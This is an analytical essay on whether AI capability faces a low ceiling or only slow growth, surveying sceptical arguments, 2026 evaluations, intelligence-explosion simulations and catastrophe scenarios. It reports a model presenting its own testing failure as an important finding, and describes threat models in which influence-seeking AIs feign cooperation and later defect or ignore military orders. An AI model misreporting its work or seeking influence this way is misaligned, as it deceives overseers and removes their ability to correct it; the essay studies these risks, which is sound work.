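Many arguments for a low ceiling on AI capability only support the claim that it will rise slowly. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, objects to extrapolating AI's recent progress because the more anybody knows, the harder it becomes to learn more. That may well be true, but an AI could keep making discoveries even if each was harder than the last.

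In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, diminishing returns lower the exponent r, but capability (A) never stops rising. If r is −1 and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes eight, the third 32, and so on. Ord notes that standard economic models of this kind can't produce a ceiling from diminishing returns alone. But when returns diminish this steeply, ten doublings would take about 700,000 years. For anybody alive today, that is effectively a ceiling unless somebody raises k by greatly increasing the resources.

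The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He notes that maintaining the pace of progress in computer chips has come to take about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs, since exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. He is arguing against the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses humans. If improvement doesn't accelerate, that claim is false, but AI could still far surpass humans later.

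Thorstad's evidence from games also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Improvement in chess is linear in ratings but exponential in the odds of winning, so it can't show on its own that intelligence has diminishing returns. His evidence from weather forecasting is better, because a day of useful warning is worth about the same to a farmer whichever scale researchers prefer. His one argument about how high capability can go is that the parts of a chip cannot shrink much further. That limit applies to the present kind of hardware, and developers can also buy more chips or write more efficient software.

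In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet uses science as a whole as his example. Scientists have long used their discoveries to build better instruments and computers, which helped them make further discoveries. He thinks progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort, because new bottlenecks keep appearing and researchers find it harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. This argument, too, is about speed rather than the ceiling. Three centuries of linear progress took science from Newton's laws to nuclear reactors and gene editing, and AI that followed the same pattern could end up very far above us.

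A recent simulation shows how an argument about the limits of intelligence can concern only time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the most promising one. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive. Its chance of testing a productive one is

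β + (1 − β)r

If half of the hypotheses are productive, a more intelligent agent with a β of 0.9 makes discoveries only 1.7 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. If one in a hundred is productive, it is about eight times as fast, and the advantage never exceeds ninefold, however rare productive hypotheses become. Testing a hypothesis takes the same time for every agent. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might with physical experiments, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to make every available gain, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

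Luuk measures how long the agents take to finish, so the result doesn't limit how much they end up knowing. The ninefold maximum also depends on what the model leaves out. Its agents can only choose among existing hypotheses, while a more intelligent scientist might think of a new one or design an experiment that tests a hundred at once. The basic point about waiting for experiments still holds, though Luuk grants that it is much weaker for purely digital work.

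### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

The best-known case against superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. It argues that companies and institutions will take decades to adapt to AI, which is a claim about speed. It also makes a claim about the ceiling, that people are already close to the best possible performance in many important activities. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

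The forecasting prediction assumes that no forecaster can remove all error. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Researchers often grade forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so a lower score is better. Over many such elections, an ideal forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and an ordinary one who says 60% scores 0.22. More intelligence could therefore improve the ordinary forecaster's average score by at most 0.01.

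How predictable an event is depends partly on who is forecasting it. An AI that had read every local newspaper and studied every district might have good reason to predict an election result with 90% confidence. Small advantages can also add up. An investor who is right 52% of the time instead of 50% gains very little from one trade but a great deal from a million. Persuasion is harder to assess, because an AI that can change someone's answer to a survey question may not be able to talk them into giving away their savings.

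Comparing AI with people who use software can also mislead. If the software includes the AI itself, a person can match the AI by copying its answer. The prediction that AI won't beat a team of people and AI could then come true even if the AI were superintelligent and the people contributed nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of the case for a high ceiling by arguing that human ability depends on tools as well as brains. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but can do things those ancestors would have thought superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to human ability, as earlier tools did. Their argument is stronger for AI that people direct than for AI that acts for itself, which would have the same tools and could use them much faster.

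Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reputation of *AI as Normal Technology* for predicting that AI will stay weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was surprised that Narayanan seemed to expect a gradual path to AI able to run a whole company without human input. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity such as through recursive self-improvement". He later argued in a Substack note that even if AI did every task people could specify, people would still be needed for the hard-to-define work between tasks. He made an exception for fully automated AI research, which could upset this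 balance between AI and human work. His 2026 position is therefore conditional and mostly about speed.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion but largely accepts their view of speed. It grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers that the wrong question because AI could take longer and still change human life more than any earlier technology.

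Chollet also argues in his essay that there is no general ability for an AI to increase without limit, because intelligence always fits a particular situation, as an octopus's nervous system fits an octopus's body. He adds that most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in language, books and institutions. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is regular enough for one kind of mind to do well in very many situations. People have worked out how stars burn, though nothing in their ancestors' lives required it. Chollet's point about books and institutions is stronger, but language models learn from much of the same written record in a few months.

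In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Grace raised the related doubt that more intelligence might bring an AI less power than the comparison between humans and other animals suggests. Humans dominate other animals largely because of knowledge that people have built up and shared over many generations, and a person alone in a forest does not dominate much. Among humans, the most intelligent are not generally the most powerful. Luuk makes a similar point about Archimedes, who could not have reasoned his way to modern technology without the knowledge it depends on.

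Grace's argument limits what we can conclude from a high ceiling on AI capability, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is low. The argument is strongest against a single AI with no money, allies or access to equipment. It is weaker against millions of copies that share everything they learn, since they would have the kind of collective advantage that she credits for human success. The evidence from human careers is also limited, because the people compared all have similar brains, while an AI might work differently.

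### What the models of 2026 can and cannot do

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could take over its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and drafting a short research article, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every task still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back.

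The models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer had made a simple one.

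Epoch repeated the trial with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

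The trial is good evidence that high test scores can overstate what a model can do in a job, but poor evidence for a ceiling on capability. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's didn't change. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI can't do.

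AI scores on paid freelance work are also low but improving fast. The Remote Labor Index covers projects such as architectural drawings, video animation and web apps, and counts a success when human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index first appeared, but we can't infer from these figures where the rise will end.

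Past predictions of AI's limits have often been too low. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will advance, not the direction.

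#### From one field to another

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Claude shows that AI can help solve a problem that humans had failed to solve for 167 years. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on human writing can never go beyond what humans have written. It also weakens the idea that AI must level off at human ability, since the human level was not special in mathematics. Both ideas are general claims about AI, so a single good counterexample is enough to refute either one.

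Even if AI surpasses people at mathematics, it may not surpass them at everything. Mathematics is unusually favourable because a computer can check a proof, so a model can attempt millions of problems in training and learn from each result. There is no comparable check on whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking, so developers often rely on human judges, who cannot reward qualities they don't notice. This might limit AI to roughly the level of the judges' taste, though that is probably above most people's own work, since it is easier to recognise a good novel than to write one.

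Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found a gap of this kind when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but identified none of them itself. Mollick calls it "almost" an AGI, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer.

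Differences between fields also appear where answers are easier to check. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found the same pattern in Astra's successor, which came first overall on a set of 206 professional tasks but did badly at software engineering. These differences are modest compared with the general rise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's overall index, so one new release gained more than the gap between Astra's two fields. Abilities seem to rise together, but at different rates and perhaps towards different ceilings.

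A computer can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but thinking of the method takes judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a method as good as one that humans had recently discovered and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. An AI that could do much better might find ways to train the taste and judgement that current models lack, so the ceiling on AI capability in fields that require them may depend on how good AI becomes at AI research.

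## What the answer to one question implies about the others

A slow rise in AI capability does not imply a low ceiling, even if AI's own research helps determine how high AI can go. In the logistic equation, which describes growth that levels off, one constant sets how quickly capability doubles at first and another sets the ceiling, and each can take any value regardless of the other. AI has changed most jobs only gradually, but this doesn't mean it will end up as just one more useful tool.

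Two hypothetical AIs start at a capability of 1. The fast one doubles every month at first but has a ceiling of 10. The slow one takes a year to double for the first time and has a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Time since the start | Quick AI, ceiling of 10 | Slow AI, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 10 | 2 |
| 3 years 4 months | 10 | 10 |
| 5 years | 10 | 32 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1,023 |
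| 20 years | 10 | 512,000 |

The quick AI stays ahead for more than three years, and then the slow one overtakes it for good. Whether the slow AI is slow also depends on how growth is measured. Its percentage growth is fastest at the beginning, but its growth in units per year peaks halfway to the ceiling, where it gains about 173,000 units a year, compared with a maximum of about 21 units a year for the quick AI.

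### Guessing the ceiling from early data

Early measurements can't reveal a ceiling this far away. The slow AI's capability after five years would still be 32 if its ceiling were a billion instead of a million, and the two versions would be within about 3% of each other even after 15 years.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR fits an exponential curve to its time-horizon data instead of a logistic one. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can give the fitted logistic curve "wildly different asymptotes".

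*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve fitted well and put the fastest growth on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. METR gave GPT-5, released two months after that date, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours.

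Eleven days after the date on their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is above four hours, although METR had enlarged its task set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low.

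Ge and colleagues also built a more careful model, which multiplies basic ability by reasoning and has each level off separately. It tracked METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. So progress on tasks that a computer can check had not levelled off by November.

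Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, though they didn't claim to know that a plateau was coming. Part of their argument survives. Steady growth can come from a series of technologies that each level off. Suppose every new technique multiplies ability by 100 over three years and then stops helping, but another always arrives in time to replace it. Ability then grows about 4.6-fold a year. If one day no new technique arrives, growth stops, and there would have been no sign of this in the earlier curve.

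Early data are more useful for measuring speed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever way he handled the uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

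Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do at work. For the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. This is a good reason to expect AI capability to rise more slowly outside the tests, but it isn't evidence of a low ceiling, because the slow AI in the example would also have a small figure that grows slowly in its first few years.

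### Slow growth and slowing growth

A falling growth rate is some evidence that the ceiling on AI capability is near, but a low growth rate alone is not. In the logistic equation, the percentage growth rate falls as capability approaches the ceiling. When the rate has dropped to 90% of its original value, capability is at a tenth of the ceiling. When it has dropped to half, capability is at half the ceiling and has one doubling left.

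Growth can slow even without a ceiling, as it does in the growth equation when r is 0.5. Someone who sees growth fall to half its original rate can't tell whether AI has one doubling left or an unlimited number, each taking 1.4 times as long as the one before. To find out, they would have to watch most of another doubling or learn why growth had slowed. The reason could be a shortage of chips or a technique that had stopped yielding improvements.

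Returns can also be falling while the pace of progress stays steady. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress at twice its former pace.

Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is weak evidence against a capability ceiling just above today's AI. It can't rule out a higher one, because growth on a logistic curve hardly slows until capability is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

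### A simulation that links speed to the ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) connects the two questions directly. In it, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. They assume the company can replace each human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software. The result depends mainly on three inputs.

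| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (doublings of software for each doubling of research effort) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software improve 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. A survey of five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. Forethought chose a median estimate of 8 to be cautious.

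The estimate of returns to research starts from a measurement in computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Adjusting for greater capability and for improvements made after the main training raises this to about 4. Adjusting for the fixed supply of chips and for ideas getting harder to find lowers it to 1.2. Since progress accelerates only if the number is above 1, a modest error in any step could reverse the result.

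The simulation estimates the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI with human learning. Training the first AI of this kind might take 100 to a million times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning could itself be improved upon, because people don't live long enough to learn from much data, spend a lot of time on irrelevant things and can't copy what they know into one another's heads. Guesses about these and other factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

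The simulation then repeats a simple calculation. Software doubles, the returns to research fall by a fixed amount, and the new returns determine how long the next doubling takes. The amount is chosen so that the returns reach zero exactly at the ceiling. Before the speed-up software doubled every three months, so with a speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days. Running this many times with random values for the inputs gives the following probabilities:

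| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress is a millionfold increase. Greenblatt estimates that such an increase might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AIs as good as top experts would then have 30 million that were better than any expert.

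#### How far the link goes

Making ten years of AI progress in one year requires a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute away. If only eight years' worth of improvement is possible, nobody can make ten years' worth, however fast they go. Making 30 years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude, or an entirely new way of building AI that didn't depend on more effective compute.

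A distant ceiling also gives progress longer to accelerate. With returns that start at 1.2, software stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or about two orders of magnitude at the median. With returns that start at 3.6, it accelerates for nearly three quarters of the distance, which is more than 11 orders of magnitude if the ceiling is 16 away, but only about four if the ceiling is 6 away.

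A distant ceiling isn't enough to make AI capability rise fast. If the returns to research start at 0.4 and the other inputs have their median values, each doubling takes at least 37% longer than the one before. The first takes 11 days, but the eleventh takes more than eight months. The ceiling mainly affects the chance of the most extreme speeds. When Davidson tried a version in which software could surpass human learning by up to 16 orders of magnitude instead of 10, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed.

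This link is partly an assumption. Nobody has measured how returns change as software nears its limits. Forethought assumes a steady decline, but says this could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before the ceiling because researchers lack the chips for very large experiments, or they might hold up until just before it. The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. For example, the estimate includes the possibility that a better learning algorithm than the brain's might be 3 to 30 times as efficient, and there is no clear reason why it couldn't be 300 times as efficient.

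The simulation also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress, and treats capability as a single number. Its starting point may already be out of date. Cotra's estimate that algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before would put the company at the bottom of the range for the initial speed-up, well before AI can do all of the research. If so, developers will have found many of the easy improvements before the simulation begins. Forethought also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, with returns and limits adjusted for the earlier start. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, so capability could still rise quickly after a gradual start.

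### Three feedback loops

Holding the number of chips fixed simplifies the calculation but leaves out the slowest ways for AI to improve itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the finished plant.

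They expect AI to take over the software loop first, then chip design, then factory building. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it. Chip design is also mostly mental work, but much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and testing a design requires physical experiments. Building factories requires advanced robots. The delays get longer in the same order. Training a new model takes about three months, printing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

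The feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production each have their own estimated limit. Software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, five to match the efficiency of human learning and seven beyond it. Chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude with present methods, and by about six in total before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine using all of the Sun's energy.

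The loops add up, because AI that can build chip factories can also design chips and write software.

| What drives the explosion | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Total room to grow, in orders of magnitude | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Months | About 50% | About 12 | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months | About 75% | About 18 | The same owners, with influence for chip-makers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
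| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years | About 90% | About 23 | Also owners of mines, power plants and factories, including in China and the Gulf states |

The slowest and most widely shared of these explosions also raises capability the most. If every thousandfold increase in effective compute adds as much capability as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the whole sequence would bring nearly eight such advances, compared with four from software alone. The probabilities in the table ignore regulation and war, and all the numbers are very rough. But even if they are wrong by several orders of magnitude, adding a feedback loop can only raise the limit on capability.

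In any given situation, adding a feedback loop can only speed up the rise. A rise that has to wait for factories is still slow, because it happens only when the faster loops are too weak to cause an explosion. If software alone were enough, the explosion would happen before anyone had time to build a factory.

Davidson and colleagues find three sequences plausible. In the rapid one, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months and helps shorten the delays in making chips, so the other feedback loops take over before progress slows noticeably. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough on their own. AI at first improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace, then speeds up as robots build more factories, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

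The bumpy sequence is the hardest to recognise while it is happening. Software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the industrial loops start later. Anyone who fitted a logistic curve during the pause would probably conclude that AI had reached its ceiling, although by these estimates about 20 of 23 orders of magnitude would remain. Davidson and colleagues note that people have done relatively little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy sequences, in which far superhuman AI arrives only after long delays.

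### Which inferences hold

Some answers do constrain others, though usually in one direction only.

| If | does it follow that | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the rise is slow | the ceiling is low? | No. A yearly doubling can continue for decades |
| the rise is fast | the ceiling is high? | No. A fast rise can stop early |
| AI makes ten years of progress in one | the ceiling was at least that far away? | Yes |
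| growth is slowing | the ceiling is near? | It is some evidence, but scarce chips or harder ideas have the same effect |
| the ceiling is high | the rise will be fast or sudden? | No. At ten times a year, 23 orders of magnitude take 23 years |
| the ceiling is high | one system will pull ahead? | No. There is more room for a gap, but nothing that opens it |
| the ceiling is near | no AI can become far more capable than the rest? | Yes, though its owner may still have more copies |
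| progress speeds up | the leader's advantage grows? | Yes, if followers stay the same number of months behind |
| many developers rise together | the ceiling is low? | No. They may all be going a long way |
| nothing sudden happens | there is no danger? | No. It depends on where the rise ends and what people do in the meantime |

Faster progress makes a six-month lead a bigger advantage, but a developer can get a large lead without fast progress, by buying most of the chips.

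A high ceiling doesn't imply a fast or local takeoff, though people who believe in a high ceiling often assume it does. Comparing neurons with transistors gives good reason to think that machines could far surpass human brains, but it doesn't show how long this would take or how many companies would be involved. The laws of physics are the same for every developer, so the limits they set don't show whether one developer would pull far ahead of the rest. For a single AI to overtake the world in a week, returns to research would also have to be strong, delays short and secrets well kept, and evidence for a high ceiling doesn't support any of these conditions.

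Evidence against that scenario isn't evidence of safety. If self-improvement takes years and a dozen companies stay level with one another, there is no danger of one AI seizing control before anybody notices. But the companies might still lose control of AI far more capable than their staff. That risk depends much more on the ceiling of AI capability, and on how well the companies use the time, than on speed or locality.

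### Direction, speed and scale

Williams, who counts himself among the sceptics, usefully separates these disputes by describing three beliefs that are common among people who work on AI safety. The first is that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the third is that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Each belief combines a view about the direction of change with a view about its speed and scale.

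Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the change. They suggest that self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence "more uneven and less powerful", and the transformation more gradual. He finds none of them decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Even if the sceptics are right, AI would still be heading where the believers say it is, which he considers hugely important.

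One of Williams's general reasons for doubt works well against predictions of a fast transformation. Williams argues that extraordinary things rarely happen, and the believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. This objection gets stronger as the predicted period gets shorter. It is much weaker against the same transformation spread over a century, since the last two centuries also changed the world enormously. Somebody persuaded by it should expect advanced AI to come later, but has little reason to expect it to be weaker when it arrives.

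Scale is harder to set aside. The quick AI with a ceiling of 10 and the slow AI with a ceiling of a million are both going up, so a person who said only that would be right about both. Three possible ceilings show how much the difference matters:

- AI might match experts at work that a computer can check but remain worse at judgement. Companies would still need people to decide what to do and whether the result was any good.
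- AI might match the best human experts at everything and go no further. Millions of fast copies could still transform the economy and take over most jobs, but a human expert could follow any single piece of their work.
- AI might go as far beyond experts as experts are beyond beginners, or much further. People might then be unable to tell whether its plans were sound, even with plenty of time to study them.

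All three fit Williams's description of the direction, but they call for different preparations, and a delay of 20 years wouldn't turn one into another. "Less powerful" could describe either of the first two, or an AI slightly less superhuman than the believers expect. A sceptic who uses the phrase needs to specify a level of capability before anyone can work out what follows from it.

Some sceptics do strongly dispute the scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims that it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and rejects. Two are about speed: that AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast it can improve. Another, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", is about the ceiling. If it were true, the believers would be wrong about more than timing. The list is an opponent's summary, but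 it shows that scale is part of the disagreement.

The last claim on the list is that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. A long delay can be a good reason to wait, since people will know more later and may have better tools. But whether to wait also depends on how long the preparations take and how bad the outcome could be. If it takes 15 years to build institutions that can control very capable AI, and such AI is 20 years away, the work has to start within five years. Starting later would be reasonable for someone who expects a low ceiling, but not for someone who only expects a slow rise.

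## Dangers that remain if the rise is slow and widely shared

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on a sudden rise in capability. In the best-known scenario, one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage before anybody can respond, which is unlikely if the rise is slow and widely shared. Other arguments require only that AI becomes very capable and widely used.

| Argument | Needs a sudden rise or a single leader? | What else it needs |
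|---|---|---|
| One AI overpowers the world by surprise | Yes | Well-kept secrets and a large lead |
| AI pursues whatever people can measure | No | AI whose work people can no longer check |
| Many AIs seek influence, then turn on people | No | Training that produces such AIs, and a society that depends on them |
| People lose influence because nobody needs their work | No | AI that is better and cheaper at nearly every job |
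| The first AI able to take over has the wrong goals | No | AI able to defeat humanity, alone or with other AIs |

A low ceiling would weaken all five arguments, though by different amounts. The argument about work requires only that AI be about as good as human workers, while most of the others require AI that people can't supervise or resist.

### Christiano's account of failure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thought that catastrophe probably would not begin with a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise. He described a slow failure and a more violent one that could grow out of it. The slow failure rests on four premises:

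1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob find out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.
3. People correct the measures when they see them going wrong. Eventually the world becomes too complicated for them to do this unaided, and they leave it to more AI, which also pursues something measurable.
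4. Any country that holds back falls behind the others economically and militarily.

A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first this would mostly mean preventing crime, but later it could mean hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Since people would be getting richer for a while, they might never agree that something had gone wrong.

The violent failure starts with training. Developers in effect search through a huge number of possible AIs and keep those that perform well. An AI that wanted influence would perform well so that people would use it. If developers then gave more responsibility to AIs that seemed cooperative, they would be rewarding the appearance of cooperation. Once AI could outthink people, only other AIs could detect the influence-seekers, and those AIs would come from the same kind of training.

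Such AIs would make themselves useful for as long as people could replace them. Their incentives would change once society depended on them too heavily to recover if many failed at once. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with each failure setting off others. It could also happen without violence, if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

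The least certain premise is that training will produce AIs that seek influence. Christiano thought this very plausible but said he didn't know how often it would happen. Developers change an AI gradually, so it might come to want roughly the right things before it is clever enough to gain influence by pretending to want them.

These dangers don't require a sudden rise in AI capability. Christiano called fast takeoff a risk factor, but he was scared "even if we have several years". In a fast enough takeoff, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside an AI company instead of across the world.

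Christiano made clear in the comments under his post that he did not expect the gradual stage to last long. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that the post left readers thinking that no robot armies would seize control. Christiano agreed that they would, perhaps about a year after things had gone wrong. Shulman also doubted that a partial failure could last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose almost everything else. If he is right, a long rise helps only if it gives people more time in which they can still correct mistakes.

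### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI sought influence and every AI did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also have influence because all three need human work and thought. That need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

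In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose to those that didn't. The shift away from human workers could start early, since few people would train for years for a job that AI was about to take.

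States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, where they can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government funded by AI profits might be too. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI could keep spreading it without them.

The next premise is that AI would follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from addictive entertainment could use AI to make it more addictive. Problems in one area would also spread to the others, for instance if AI companies used their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A remedy in one area could also cause problems in another. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer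 depended on them.

The final premise is that these changes together would leave people unable to command resources or influence what happens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In a relative loss, the economy might grow tenfold while the share that people control falls from 60% to 12%. People would be twice as rich but have a fifth of their former share of economic power. In an absolute loss, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because in one simple model wages rise at first and collapse only as AI approaches full automation.

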